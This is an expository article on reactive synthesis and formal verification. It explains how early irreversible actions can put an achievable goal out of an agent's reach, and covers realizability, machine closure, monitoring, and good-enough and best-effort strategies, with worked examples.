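# How early irreversible actions can put an achievable goal out of an agent's reach

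## What does it mean for an agent to lose a goal it could have met?

An agent that must act before it knows what will happen can take a step that permanently rules out a goal it could have achieved when it started. For example, a buyer can spend the budget on the wrong part, or a robot can roll down a ramp too steep to climb back up. Computer scientists, control engineers and economists have worked on this problem, mostly separately. The clearest definitions come from reactive synthesis, the branch of computer science that tries to build a program automatically from a description of what the program must achieve.

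### Agents, histories and strategies

The setting has two sides that move in turn, the agent and its environment. The environment is everything the agent does not control, such as other people, the weather or the next input to a program. Its moves need not be intentional. In *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues model the environment as a function from past events to its next move, and note that this does not require treating it as rational.

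A *history* is the finite sequence of the agent's actions and the environment's moves so far, and a *continuation* is any way that history could go on. A *goal* divides complete courses of events into successes and failures. An *online agent* must choose each action knowing only the history. Walukiewicz's *Synthesis with finite automata* describes a simple version of this restriction, in which a device reads a stream of bits and must write one bit after each bit it reads, before reading the next. The device can remember everything it has read, but it cannot look ahead.

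A *strategy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. It is more than an everyday plan because it specifies a response to each thing the environment might do. For example, "wait until tomorrow, then buy whichever part turns out to be necessary" is a strategy, while "buy part A tomorrow" is a fixed action.

### Three things "achievable" can mean

Calling a goal achievable can mean any of three things, which Kupferman, Sadigh and Seshia compare in *Synthesis with Clairvoyance*. Here *x* is the complete sequence of the environment's moves, *y* is the complete sequence of the agent's actions, and *f* is a strategy.

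- The goal is *satisfiable* if there is an *x* and there is a *y* that together meet it.
- The goal is *achievable in hindsight* if for every *x* there is a *y* that meets it. (Kupferman and colleagues write "universally satisfiable".)
- The goal is *realizable* if there is an *f* such that, for every *x*, the actions that *f* gives in response to *x* meet it.

Achievability in hindsight and realizability differ in the order of "for every" and "there is". A goal is achievable in hindsight if for every *x* there is a *y* that meets it, so *y* can depend on the whole of *x*, including moves that have not happened yet. A goal is realizable if there is a single strategy that meets it for every *x*, and that strategy must act the same way in any two futures until they differ. Every realizable goal is achievable in hindsight, and every goal achievable in hindsight is satisfiable, but neither converse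 holds.

Kupferman and colleagues show this with two simple goals. At every step, the environment switches a signal *q* on or off, and the agent does the same with a signal *p*. The goal "*q* is always on" is satisfiable, because some course of events meets it, but the agent cannot meet it once the environment switches *q* off. The goal "*p* always matches *q*" is achievable in hindsight, because every sequence of *q*'s has a matching sequence of *p*'s. But it is not realizable in their setting, because the agent sets *p* first and the environment could begin with the opposite value, whatever the agent's strategy. If the agent goes second, as Walukiewicz's device does, it can copy *q*.

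Seeing one move further is not always enough. Walukiewicz considers a device that must write finitely many 1s exactly when its input contains infinitely many. This would be trivial for a device that could see the whole input, since it could write only 0s if the input had infinitely many 1s and only 1s otherwise. An online device, which has to write as it reads, can't do it. If it receives only 0s, it must eventually write a 1, since the 0s might go on forever. If it then receives a single 1 followed by more 0s, it must eventually write another 1. Repeating this forever puts infinitely many 1s in both the input and the output. A device that sees a thousand bits ahead fails in the same way, because no finite stretch of input settles whether the 1s will stop.

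The three claims also differ in how hard they are to check. For goals in linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements with "always" and "eventually", Kupferman and colleagues list satisfiability as PSPACE-complete, achievability in hindsight as EXPSPACE-complete and realizability as 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time needed to decide realizability can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the goal's description.

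### Buying a part in time

Suppose an agent has 100 to spend and must have the part it needs by tomorrow evening. It needs either part A or part B, but won't learn which until tomorrow morning. Either part costs 60 today, with no refund, and 90 tomorrow. This goal is realizable because the agent can wait until it knows which part it needs, then buy it for 90.

Other first steps leave the agent worse off, to different degrees. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin) sorts histories into three kinds. A history is *winning* if some strategy still guarantees the goal, *pending* if no strategy guarantees it but some continuation meets it, and *losing* if no continuation meets it.

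An agent that waits today has a winning history. An agent that buys A today has 40 left. If it turns out to need A, it has succeeded and saved 30, but if it turns out to need B, it cannot pay 90, so its history is pending. An agent that spends 60 today on a useless part C also has 40 left, but its history is losing because 40 buys neither A nor B at either day's price. Buying C is a *goal loss*, the step from a history in which the goal is still within reach to one in which it is not. Buying A gives up only the guarantee of meeting the goal, and the goal loss comes the next morning only if the agent needs B.

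It follows from the definitions that a losing history stays losing, and that only the agent can turn a winning history into a pending one. The environment cannot do this because a strategy that guarantees the goal already covers every move the environment can make. The agent can regain the guarantee only through a move by the environment, because if the agent had an action that led from a pending history to a winning one, the pending history would already have been winning.

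Ehlers and Finkbeiner build a monitor on this idea in *Monitoring Realizability*. Their example is a car's ignition controller, which must charge a coil before it emits a spark, may start charging only when an ignition request arrives, and must eventually answer every request with a spark. In their example run, a request arrives and the controller fails to charge the coil in the next step. It has not yet violated any requirement, because a spark can still follow if the driver asks again. But the controller can no longer produce a spark without that second request, so the monitor raises an alarm at this step. The driver does ask again, the controller charges the coil, and it can once more guarantee a spark. The alarm was still correct, because a properly working controller would not have let its success depend on a second request. A monitor that checked only for violations would have missed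 the fault.

### When the shop closes tonight

Now suppose the shop closes tonight and does not reopen before the deadline, so the agent must buy today or not at all. The goal is still achievable in hindsight, because the agent could meet it by buying whichever part it turns out to need. But the agent cannot tell which part that is until the morning, and 100 is not enough to buy both at 60 each. No strategy therefore guarantees the goal, so the history is pending before the agent has done anything.

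| What the agent does today | Money left | Shop open tomorrow | Shop closes tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 100 | winning | losing |
| Buys A | 40 | pending | pending |
| Buys C | 40 | losing | losing |

Waiting was the only safe step when the shop stayed open, but here it loses the goal just as buying C does. An agent that treats doing nothing as the cautious choice will sometimes lose its goal by waiting.

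Kupferman and colleagues call a system *hopeful* after a history if the goal is still achievable in hindsight from there. A system can stop being hopeful while its history is still pending. The agent at the closing shop is hopeful until it buys something. Once it has bought A, its history is still pending, but it can no longer succeed in one of the two futures.

Either of two changes makes the goal realizable. With a budget of 120, the agent can buy both parts without knowing which one it needs. If it learns today which part it needs, it can buy that part for 60 and keep 40. Kupferman and colleagues generalise the second change as *look-ahead*: the agent chooses its action for step *j* after seeing the environment's moves up to step *j* + *k*. With *k* = 0 this is ordinary realizability, and with infinite look-ahead it is achievability in hindsight.

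For regular goals, those that a finite automaton can recognise, we know fairly exactly how much look-ahead an agent could need. Zimmermann (2020), in *Approximating the Minimal Lookahead Needed to Win Infinite Games*, reports Holtmann, Kaiser and Thomas's result that either a bounded look-ahead, at most doubly exponential in size, is enough, or no look-ahead helps, even one that keeps growing. Klein and Zimmermann (2014), in *How Much Lookahead is Needed to Win Infinite Games?*, lowered the bound to a single exponential and showed that some goals require that much. Finding out more before acting therefore solves the problem of the closing shop, but it doesn't work for every regular goal, since no finite look-ahead is enough for Walukiewicz's stream of 1s.

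All this depends on defining hindsight with a fixed sequence *x*, which does not react to the agent. Suppose instead that the environment followed the rule "the agent will need whichever part it did not buy". An agent that knew this rule in advance would still fail. In *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, Abadi, Lamport and Wolper proved that if an agent can succeed against every reacting environment when it knows the environment's rule, it can also succeed without knowing the rule. This holds for a very wide class of goals (the Borel sets, which include everything one can write in temporal logic). The proof uses Donald Martin's theorem that in infinite games with such goals, one side or the other always has a winning strategy. If the agent has none, the environment has a single rule that defeats anything the agent could do. The gap between hindsight and realizability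 therefore appears only when we measure the agent against fixed futures, such as tomorrow's weather.

### Throwing a goal away, and never having had it

If an agent buys A today and finds tomorrow that it needs B, whether it acted badly depends on the shop. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passive from inexcusable responsibility, using the example of a robot that looks after a plant. The robot can water the plant in the morning and in the afternoon, and it may rain at either time. The robot never waters the plant, no rain falls, and the plant dies. The robot has *passive responsibility*, meaning that another choice would have prevented the outcome, given what the environment did. This is a weak charge because it judges the robot in hindsight. The responsibility is *inexcusable* if the robot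 also had an alternative strategy that does at least as well whatever the environment does, and that would have prevented the outcome this time.

By this standard, an agent that buys A is passively responsible in both versions of the example, since buying B would have worked. If the shop is open tomorrow, the agent has no excuse, because waiting succeeds in both futures. If the shop closes tonight, the agent has an excuse, because no alternative was at least as good in both futures. Buying B would have failed had the need been A, and waiting fails in both. In that version, buying A was what Aminof and colleagues call a best-effort strategy. An agent that buys C has no excuse in either version.

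The buyer with the open shop could have met its goal, but its own choices put the goal out of reach. Training the buyer with the closing shop to choose parts more carefully would not help, because it could never have met its goal. The problem is in the task, and fixing it means giving the buyer more money or earlier information.

### Where the distinction came from

The question is older than the word "realizable". In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that takes a requirement on a circuit and either finds a circuit that satisfies it or determines that there is none (quoted in Thomas, 2007, *Constructing Winning Strategies in Infinite Games*). By 1960 Julius Richard Büchi could decide whether every input sequence has an output sequence that meets the requirement. Walukiewicz recounts that Church's own problem, in which the circuit must produce its output as the input arrives,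 took almost another decade to solve.

In the early 1980s, researchers used a different method to derive programs from temporal logic. Emerson and Clarke, and also Manna and Wolper, extracted a program from a proof that the specification is satisfiable, as van der Meyden and Vardi (2013) describe in *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications*. This suits a closed system, which has no environment. In an open system, the resulting program can handle only some of what the environment may do, because proving satisfiability only requires some *x* and *y* that meet the specification together, and that *x* can be a convenient one. Late in the decade, Pnueli and Rosner, Dill, and Abadi, Lamport and Wolper all argued for treating the problem as a game against the environment, in which a correct program is a winning strategy. Wolper was thus correcting his own earlier method. In a note on the 1989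 paper by Abadi and colleagues, Lamport recalls that several people had the idea independently at about the same time, and that Abadi remembers taking the word "realizability" from intuitionistic logic.

Abadi and colleagues also worried that engineers could prove a set of components will work together without noticing that one of them can't be built as described. If someone notices during construction, the engineers have to revise the design and repeat the proof. If nobody does, the finished system will differ from the design they proved correct, and it may deadlock.

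Checking for this is simple in principle when the specification contains only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Such a specification is unrealizable exactly when the environment can make the bad thing happen. Liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, are harder to check. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a register that must eventually hold the value 1. A program cannot guarantee this if the environment can keep acting without ever giving it a turn, but the goal can become realizable if we assume that the program will get its turn. Machine closure concerns a separate question, whether the safety rules themselves can leave an agent unable to meet its liveness requirement.

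## Can rules that allow every step still leave an agent stuck?

An agent can obey every rule about its individual steps and still end up unable to reach its goal. This is a risk whenever the permitted steps and the required goals are specified separately and nobody has compared them. The most exact account of the problem comes from the theory of concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. It starts from precise definitions of safety and liveness.

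### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

A requirement is a *safety property* if every course of events that violates it has a finite beginning, called a *bad prefix*, that no continuation can repair. For example, "two processes never print at the same time" is a safety property, because once they have done so, nothing later can undo it. For an agent whose goal is to meet the requirement, a bad prefix is a losing history.

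Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) calls a requirement a *liveness property* if every finite history has some continuation that meets it. "The program eventually finishes" is one, because however long the program has run, it could still finish. A liveness property therefore has no bad prefixes.

"Defining Liveness" (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proves that every requirement combines a safety property with a liveness property. In the requirement "the barrier stays down until the train passes, and the train does pass", the safety part is that the barrier never rises before the train has passed, and the liveness part is that the train eventually passes.

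The liveness part can restrict an agent's steps as well as set its destination. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives a small example. A number *x* starts at 1, and each change multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The liveness requirement is that *x* must be odd infinitely often. Taken alone, this requirement rules out no finite history, because any history could continue with odd numbers. But under the multiplication rule, an even number stays even, so multiplying by 2, 4 or 6 is a legal step that makes the goal permanently unreachable.

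### Machine closure

Let *S* be a safety property and *L* a liveness property. The pair (*S*, *L*) is *machine closed* if every finite history that satisfies *S* has an infinite continuation that satisfies both *S* and *L*. An agent that follows the safety rules therefore never has a losing history. Equivalently, *C*(*S* ∧ *L*) = *S*, where *C*(*F*) is the strongest safety property that follows from *F*. This means that *L* adds no safety rules to those in *S*.

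A note titled *Machine Closure* illustrates a failure with an agent on a grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, must eventually reach the top right corner, and may move only up or right. An obstacle stands near the top. Here is a version with five rows and five columns:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | dead end | dead end | obstacle | open | goal |
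| 4 | dead end | dead end | obstacle | open | open |
| 3 | open | open | open | open | open |
| 2 | open | open | open | open | open |
| 1 | start | open | open | open | open |

If the agent steps up from row 3 in either of the first two columns, it breaks no rule but can no longer reach the goal, because the obstacle is to its right and it may not go back down. From column 1, it can still make two more legal moves before it gets stuck in the corner against the obstacle, so the goal is out of reach before there is any visible sign of trouble. An agent that could also move left and down would have no dead ends on this grid.

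Forbidding upward steps from row 3 in the first two columns repairs the specification. This rule removes no successful route and makes the pair machine closed. Abadi and Lamport (1988) proved in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* that every property has a machine-closed specification, so such a repair always exists. But working out the extra rule requires the map, because an agent that sees only the neighbouring cells cannot tell that row 4 is a trap.

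### From schedulers to specifications

The idea arose in work on schedulers, the components that decide which process runs next. A scheduler should be fair, which roughly means that if a choice is possible often enough, the scheduler takes it often enough. Apt, Francez and Katz (1988), in *Appraising fairness in languages for distributed programming*, pointed out that some programs cannot satisfy some definitions of fairness. Suppose fairness means that any two choices that keep becoming available must occur equally often. In their example program, both choices add 1 to a counter, but the second is available only when the counter is a multiple of 3. The program must take the first choice at least twice as often as the second, so no run is fair.

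They required that every partial run could be extended to a fair one, not just that one fair run existed, because a scheduler cannot predict how a run will continue. They called this condition *feasibility* and wanted it to stop a scheduler from "painting itself into a corner". Feasibility is machine closure, stated for a whole programming language instead of a single specification. Abadi and Lamport introduced the term "machine closed" in the same year, for a theorem about when one can show that a detailed design implements a more abstract one. The theorem required the detailed design to be machine closed.

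Without machine closure, a specification can look correct while the program deadlocks. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, gives an example with two processes that must not do a certain task, such as printing, at the same time. To print, each process raises a flag, then waits until the other's flag is down. If both raise their flags before either checks, both wait forever. The specification can rule out this deadlock with a liveness requirement that whenever a process can take a step, it eventually takes one. A process that has raised its flag while the other's is down can go ahead, so it must eventually do so, which excludes any execution in which the other process raises its flag too and blocks it for good. The requirement therefore forbids the other process from raising its flag at that point, but the code still allows it, so the program can still deadlock.

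Lamport proposed in *Fairness and Hyperfairness* (2000) that fairness should mean machine closure. The 2025 book favours a stricter definition, which Völzer and Varacca published in 2012. In their definition, two players take turns extending a history, each adding finitely many steps that obey *S*. *L* counts as fair if the second player can make the infinite result satisfy *L*, whatever the first player does.

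The stricter definition matters when there are several requirements. For example, if a lamp can switch on or off at any step, "the lamp eventually stays on for good" and "the lamp eventually stays off for good" are each machine closed with this rule, but no course of events satisfies both. Under the game definition, neither requirement is fair, because the first player can keep switching the lamp the other way. Requirements that meet the game definition can be combined safely, even infinitely many of them, as long as they can be listed one by one. Machine closure doesn't guarantee this, so an agent with several goals needs them checked together.

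### Must every specification be machine closed?

In 1990 Dederichs and Weber argued that specifications should always be machine closed. They thought Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness was anomalous because a liveness property should constrain only infinite behaviour, but could implicitly rule out finite behaviour too. Seven researchers, including Alpern, Schneider, Lamport and the three who had proposed the feasibility condition, replied in *Preserving Liveness* (Abadi, Alpern and colleagues, 1991). They agreed that most reasonable specifications would be machine closed, but thought it neither desirable nor possible to avoid the others.

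They argued in part that only the lower-level implementation has to be machine closed, and that a high-level specification can be simpler if it isn't. Their example was Lamport's specification of serializability, the requirement that overlapping database transactions have the same effect as if they had run one after another. They also pointed out that banning specifications that aren't machine closed would not get rid of them, because proving that a design implements a specification usually involves adding auxiliary variables to the design and substituting concrete quantities for abstract ones in the specification. Either step can destroy machine closure, even if the design and the specification both had it at the start.

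The reply is convincing about specifications that state only what a system should achieve. It doesn't refute Dederichs and Weber's advice for rules that an agent follows one step at a time, because those rules are the implementation. Lamport noted in 2019 that without machine closure, you can't tell whether a step is allowed from the next-step rule alone.

### Stating that the goal stays possible

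Machine closure is a relation between two properties. Linear-time logic cannot express "the goal always remains possible" as a requirement in its own right, because its formulas describe one complete course of events at a time. Suppose two lamps start dark, one with a switch that nobody has to press and the other with no switch. The second lamp has only one possible course of events, in which it stays dark forever. That course is also possible for the first lamp.

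A linear-time formula holds for a system if every possible course of events satisfies it. Suppose some formula meant "the lamp can always still light up". It would hold for the first lamp, so the course in which that lamp stays dark would satisfy it. But then it would also hold for the second lamp, which can never light up. So no linear-time formula can have this meaning.

Branching-time logic can express the requirement that a goal stay reachable, because its formulas describe the whole tree of possible futures. The formula is AG EF *goal*, where AG means "on all paths, at every point" and EF means "on some path, eventually". It holds if some path leads to the goal from every state the system can reach. Control engineers call such a system nonblocking, and some tools can check a plan against formulas like this one before an agent starts. If the agent has to meet the goal only once, *goal*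 should stand for "the agent has met the goal by now". Otherwise the formula also requires that the agent can always meet the goal again.

Linear-time methods can still establish the property for one particular system. *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) uses a system with two numbers, *x* and *y*, that both start at 0. Each step moves *x* up or down by 1 or, if *x* is 0, may move *y* up or down by 1 instead. To show that *y* can always still reach 17, Lamport adds the restriction that, from some point on, *x* moves only towards 0, *y* moves only towards 17, and the system keeps moving while it can. Under this restriction, *y* must reach 17. The restriction can begin at any time, so it rules out no finite history, and every finite history of the original system can therefore continue until *y* reaches 17.

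Lamport doubts that possibility properties reveal much about a finished system, because knowing that something might happen is of little use without knowing how likely it is. He thinks they are mainly useful for catching mistakes in a model. For example, if users can type whenever they like, a model in which typing sometimes becomes impossible is wrong. Safety checks can miss this kind of mistake, because a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties.

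### When a path exists but the agent cannot force it

AG EF does not distinguish the agent's moves from the environment's. Suppose a courier is waiting at a locked door that only a resident can open. As long as the resident can still open it, some path leads to a delivery, so AG EF holds. But the resident might never come, so the courier's history is only pending. Machine closure doesn't make the distinction either, since it requires only that a continuation exists, no matter who has to bring it about.

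AG EF can also fail when the agent has a winning strategy. In the parts example with the shop open tomorrow, it fails because the buyer could waste the money on part C. We can solve this problem by fixing the agent's strategy first and checking only the states that strategy can lead to. The courier's problem needs a definition that treats the two sides differently.

Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) define *reactive safety* in terms of strategies instead of single courses of events. A requirement is a reactive safety property if every strategy that fails to guarantee it can lead to a history that no strategy guaranteeing the requirement could have produced. The agent gives up its guarantee at the first such history, as the ignition controller did when it failed to charge the coil.

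The paper's example is a coffee machine with a coffee button and an emergency stop. After each press of the coffee button, the machine must either signal a failure at once or eventually brew coffee. After an emergency stop, it must never brew again.

This is not an ordinary safety property, because a machine can violate it without a bad prefix. If a user asks for coffee, nobody presses the stop, and the machine does nothing forever, it violates the first rule, even though it could have started brewing at any moment. For reactive safety, the mistake comes as soon as the machine lets a request wait, because it still has to brew and the user could press the stop first.

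Under Ehlers and Finkbeiner's formulas, a correct machine can't postpone its answer to a request. It must either signal failure immediately or brew coffee in its very next output, which it may do only if nobody has pressed the stop by then. Their conclusion that it must answer every request with an immediate failure signal is therefore slightly too strong. Replacing the first rule with "answer each request at once, with coffee or a failure signal" doesn't change which machines are correct, and it makes the two rules together an ordinary safety property.

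Every ordinary safety property is also a reactive one, because any strategy that can produce a bad prefix violates the property. The coffee machine example shows that the reactive class is strictly larger. That class still excludes "The machine responds differently to input 0 than to input 1", because detecting a violation requires comparing two histories, and a monitor sees only one. Ehlers and Finkbeiner proved that the reactive safety properties are exactly those that one can check by testing every run of a system against some ordinary safety property.

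Many liveness goals are also outside the class. Without the emergency stop, the coffee machine could put off brewing forever. It would have a winning strategy at every moment but fail because it never carried one out. For goals like this, avoiding every step that gives up the guarantee is not enough.

The procedure for checking whether a requirement is a reactive safety property looks for this kind of endless delay:

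1. Translate the requirement into a deterministic parity automaton. This is a finite-state machine that follows the course of events and has a number on each state. It accepts a course if the highest number that it visits infinitely often is even.
2. Convert it into an automaton that reads whole strategies, following every possible input.
3. Delete every state from which no strategy succeeds, along with every action after which some input would lead to a deleted state.
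4. Search the remaining states for a cycle whose highest number is odd.

If there is such a cycle, an agent could go round it forever without succeeding, even though success always remains possible, so the requirement is not a reactive safety property. If there is no such cycle, the remaining states form a monitor that needs to check only for bad prefixes.

For the coffee machine, the automaton has six states, two of which have odd numbers. In the first, a coffee request is waiting. In the second, a request is waiting after an emergency stop, and no strategy succeeds from there. Deleting the second state also removes every action that leaves a request waiting, so the machine can no longer reach the first. That leaves no reachable state with an odd number, and the requirement passes. For requirements in linear temporal logic, the check is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same complexity class as deciding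 realizability.

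## What can an agent do when no strategy guarantees its goal?

Suppose a flight control system can guarantee its time limits only if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When more arrive, serving them all on time is no longer a realizable goal. The system could often still meet it, though, because the planes are unlikely to all declare an emergency at once. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, use this example to argue that a system should keep trying in such cases. But standard synthesis only reports "unrealizable" and returns no strategy.

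### Synthesis as a game

Synthesis treats the agent and its environment as the two players of a game. In the version used by the tool *SemML* (2025), the environment first chooses which of its signals to switch on in each round, and then the agent chooses which of its own to switch on. The agent wins if the complete sequence of signals meets the goal. The goal is realizable if the agent has a winning strategy.

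For tasks that end, researchers often state the goal in LTLf, a form of linear temporal logic for finite sequences. To solve the game, they first translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which tracks progress on the task as events occur. They then start with the set of states in which the task is complete and work backwards, repeatedly adding any state where the agent has an action that leads into the set whatever the environment does. The goal is realizable if the final set contains the starting state.

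Almost all the computation goes into translating the goal from a formula into a deterministic automaton. If the goal is already given as a deterministic automaton that only has to reach certain states, deciding whether a strategy can guarantee it takes polynomial time, as *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) notes. But the automaton for a formula of length *n* can have roughly 2^(2^*n*) states, which is over four billion for *n* = 5. Most formulas that people write produce far smaller automata. Engineers can also use a simpler language such as GR(1), which has an efficient algorithm and, according to *Performance heuristics for GR(1) synthesis and related algorithms*, covers most of the well-known specification patterns.

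### Asking for less

The usual way to make a goal easier is to require the agent to meet it only if some assumption about the environment holds. Bloem and colleagues point out that a strategy can satisfy this requirement by making the assumption false. They compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and who could keep the promise by injuring a player.

In one formal example, a server must answer every request in the next step, assuming that clients keep sending requests forever but never repeat one before getting an answer. A server that never answers satisfies this specification, because its clients break the assumption whether they ask again or stop asking. Assumptions can also free a system from its obligations. Once more planes arrive than assumed, the flight control system may stop serving planes altogether.

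Almagor and Kupferman (2020), in *Good-Enough Synthesis*, relax the goal in a different way. They excuse the agent only when no sequence of actions would have met the goal given the environment's moves. As before, *x* is the sequence of the environment's moves, *y* is the sequence of the agent's actions and *f* is a strategy. They call *x* *hopeful* if some *y* meets the goal together with it. The strategy *f* is *good enough* if, for every hopeful *x*, *f*'s actions in response to *x* meet the goal.

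Suppose the buyer from the parts example whose shop stays open tomorrow might need part A, B or D, and nobody sells D. The goal is no longer realizable, or even achievable in hindsight, because the buyer fails whatever it does if it needs D. Only the futures in which it needs A or B are hopeful. Waiting succeeds in both, so it is good enough. Buying A today is not, because it fails in the hopeful future where the buyer needs B.

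If the shop closes tonight, no strategy is good enough, because none succeeds in both hopeful futures. The same holds for every goal that is achievable in hindsight but not realizable. All futures are then hopeful, so a good-enough strategy would have to succeed in all of them, which would make the goal realizable. Good-enough synthesis therefore helps when some futures are impossible to handle, but not when the agent's only problem is that it can't tell its futures apart in time.

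The definition also has a loophole, because it treats *x* as fixed. Suppose the seller refuses to serve rude customers. The strategy "insult the seller, then buy the right part if the seller still agrees" counts as good enough. It succeeds whenever the seller agrees, and a future in which the seller refuses is not hopeful, since no action could have met the goal given that refusal. The definition therefore excuses the agent for a refusal it caused, much as it excuses the coach. To close the loophole, the model has to specify how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

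### Guessing without seeing the rest

The problem of deciding whether a good-enough strategy exists also arises in automata theory. A nondeterministic automaton can have several transitions for the same letter, and it accepts a word if at least one sequence of transitions, called a run, is accepting. It is *history-deterministic* if some rule, using only the letters read so far, can choose transitions that form an accepting run for every word the automaton accepts. The letters correspond to the environment's moves, the transitions to the agent's actions, and the accepted words to the hopeful sequences.

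In *The 2-Token Theorem*, Lehtinen and Prakash (2025) give an automaton that accepts an infinite stream of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s if the *b*'s eventually stop or the *c*'s eventually stop. It starts by betting that one of these two letters won't appear again. If that letter appears, the automaton returns to its starting state and bets again, and it accepts if this happens only finitely often. It can accept every such stream by alternating between the two bets. After the last *b*, for example, it can lose at most one more bet, because it would then bet against *b* and never lose again.

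If the automaton can bet only once, no rule works any more, because an opponent can wait for the bet and then send only the letter the automaton bet against. The stream is acceptable, but the automaton cannot take back its wrong bet. The buyer at the closing shop has the same problem.

History-determinism can be described as a game in which an opponent supplies letters one by one and a player chooses the transitions. The player wins if the resulting run is accepting or the word has no accepting run. Solving this game directly takes exponential time, because it requires working out which words have accepting runs. In 2018, Bagnol and Kuperberg proposed a game that takes less time to solve. In their game, the opponent also builds two runs on the same word, choosing each transition after seeing the player's. The player wins if the player's run is accepting or neither of the opponent's runs is.

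Lehtinen and Prakash proved that the player can win this *2-token game* exactly when the automaton is history-deterministic. This holds for all parity automata, which accept or reject an infinite run based on which numbers, called priorities, occur infinitely often in it. Checking whether a parity automaton is history-deterministic therefore takes polynomial time if the number of priorities is fixed, and polynomial space otherwise. The best previous bound, from 2006, was exponential time. The new bounds also apply to good-enough synthesis for goals given as deterministic parity automata, since each problem reduces to the other.

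Good-enough synthesis requires less of a strategy than ordinary synthesis does, but it can be harder to compute. For goals in this form, ordinary synthesis amounts to solving a parity game, which takes quasi-polynomial time. Prakash (2025), in *History-Deterministic Parity Automata*, shows that testing history-determinism is NP-hard when the number of priorities is not fixed, and that good-enough synthesis is NP-hard by the same reductions. Tasks that end are easier to handle in practice. The method in *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* builds its automata from finite words first, which is orders of magnitude faster than using the general method.

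### Seeing further

Look-ahead can help when asking for less does not, as it did for the buyer at the closing shop. With unlimited look-ahead, every goal has a good-enough strategy, because an agent that sees all of *x* in advance can carry out a *y* that works, if one exists. Limited look-ahead is enough when a bounded stretch of the future determines what the agent must do now.

Hosch and Landweber showed in 1972 that one can decide, for a regular goal, whether some fixed amount of look-ahead is enough. According to *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2025), Klein and Zimmermann later showed that this problem is EXPTIME-complete for goals given as deterministic parity automata and PSPACE-complete for goals that only require reaching certain states.

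Many real agents learn of events late. Cars that coordinate with each other share limited bandwidth for their messages, and a computer vision system takes time to locate an obstacle. In a *game under delayed control*, the agent must choose each action before seeing the environment's latest moves. Extra delay never helps the agent, because a strategy that works with a long delay also works with a shorter one if the agent ignores the newer information.

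In the parts example, the guarantee depends on whether the buyer learns which part they need before their last chance to buy it. Suppose the shop stays open tomorrow, but the news arrives a day late, after the deadline. Waiting then no longer guarantees the right part, and the buyer is as badly off as if the shop closed tonight.

An agent can sometimes make up for a delay by remembering its own actions. Fränzle and colleagues give a game with three positions in which the agent chooses between actions *a* and *b*:

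- In position 1, both actions are safe. Action *a* leads to position 2 and action *b* leads to position 3.
- In position 2, only *a* is safe. The environment then moves the agent to position 1 or 3.
- In position 3, only *b* is safe. The environment then moves the agent to position 1 or 2.

Suppose the agent sees its position one turn late. If it was in position 2 a turn ago, it is now in 1 or 3, and *b* is safe in both. If it was in position 3, *a* is safe wherever it could be now. If it was in position 1, it can work out where it is now from the action it took there. The agent can therefore stay safe forever, even though it never knows its current position from observation alone.

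Some agents can win however late their information arrives. Fränzle and colleagues prove that an agent that can win with a certain delay, exponential in the size of the game, can win with any delay. This bound holds for safety, reachability and parity goals, and is triply exponential for goals in linear temporal logic. Their proof turns the agent with late information into a player who must reveal its moves early to an opponent with look-ahead, since both must commit to moves before they know how the other side has responded. Deciding whether an agent can win under every delay is PSPACE-complete for safety goals, EXPTIME-complete for reachability and parity goals, and 3EXPTIME-complete for goals in linear temporal logic.

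A game under delayed control may leave both sides without a strategy that is certain to win, and choosing at random can then give the agent a fair chance. Randomness adds nothing in a look-ahead game, because one side always has a strategy that is certain to win. Fränzle and colleagues show that for every rational probability there is a game that the agent, playing as well as possible, wins with exactly that probability. The buyer at the closing shop can toss a coin to choose between A and B. If its need doesn't depend on the toss, it succeeds half the time, whichever part it turns out to need.

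### Doing one's best

An agent that can neither relax its goal nor learn more can still choose better strategies over worse ones. One strategy *dominates* another if it achieves the goal against every environment behaviour that the other succeeds against. It *strictly dominates* the other if it also succeeds against at least one behaviour against which the other fails. A strategy is *best-effort* if no strategy strictly dominates it.

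The behaviours in this definition are rules that may react to the agent. In the closing shop, with A and B as the only possible needs, four kinds of rule matter:

| Which part the buyer will need | Buys A | Buys B | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, whatever it buys | succeeds | fails | fails |
| B, whatever it buys | fails | succeeds | fails |
| The part it bought | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| The part it did not buy | fails | fails | fails |

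Buying A strictly dominates waiting, and so does buying B. Neither purchase dominates the other, so both are best-effort.

Comparing every pair of strategies would be impractical in a larger problem. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) gives an equivalent test that checks one history at a time, using the three values from the parts example, ranked from winning to pending to losing. A strategy is best-effort exactly when, from every history it can reach, it does as well as the best strategy available there. If a history is winning, meaning that some strategy guarantees the goal from it, the agent's strategy must guarantee the goal too. If the history is pending, the agent's strategy must succeed for at least some behaviour of the environment. If the history is losing, any legal action will do.

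A best-effort strategy must pass this test because any strategy that fails it is strictly dominated. If a strategy does worse than it could from some history, the agent can use the best strategy available there from that point on and leave the rest unchanged. The new strategy succeeds wherever the old one did and in at least one further case.

Conversely, suppose a strategy passes the test and a rival first departs from it at a pending history. An environment that can react to the agent's action could let the original strategy succeed and make the rival fail, so the rival does not dominate it. If they first differ at a winning history, the original strategy succeeds against every environment from there, so the rival cannot do better.

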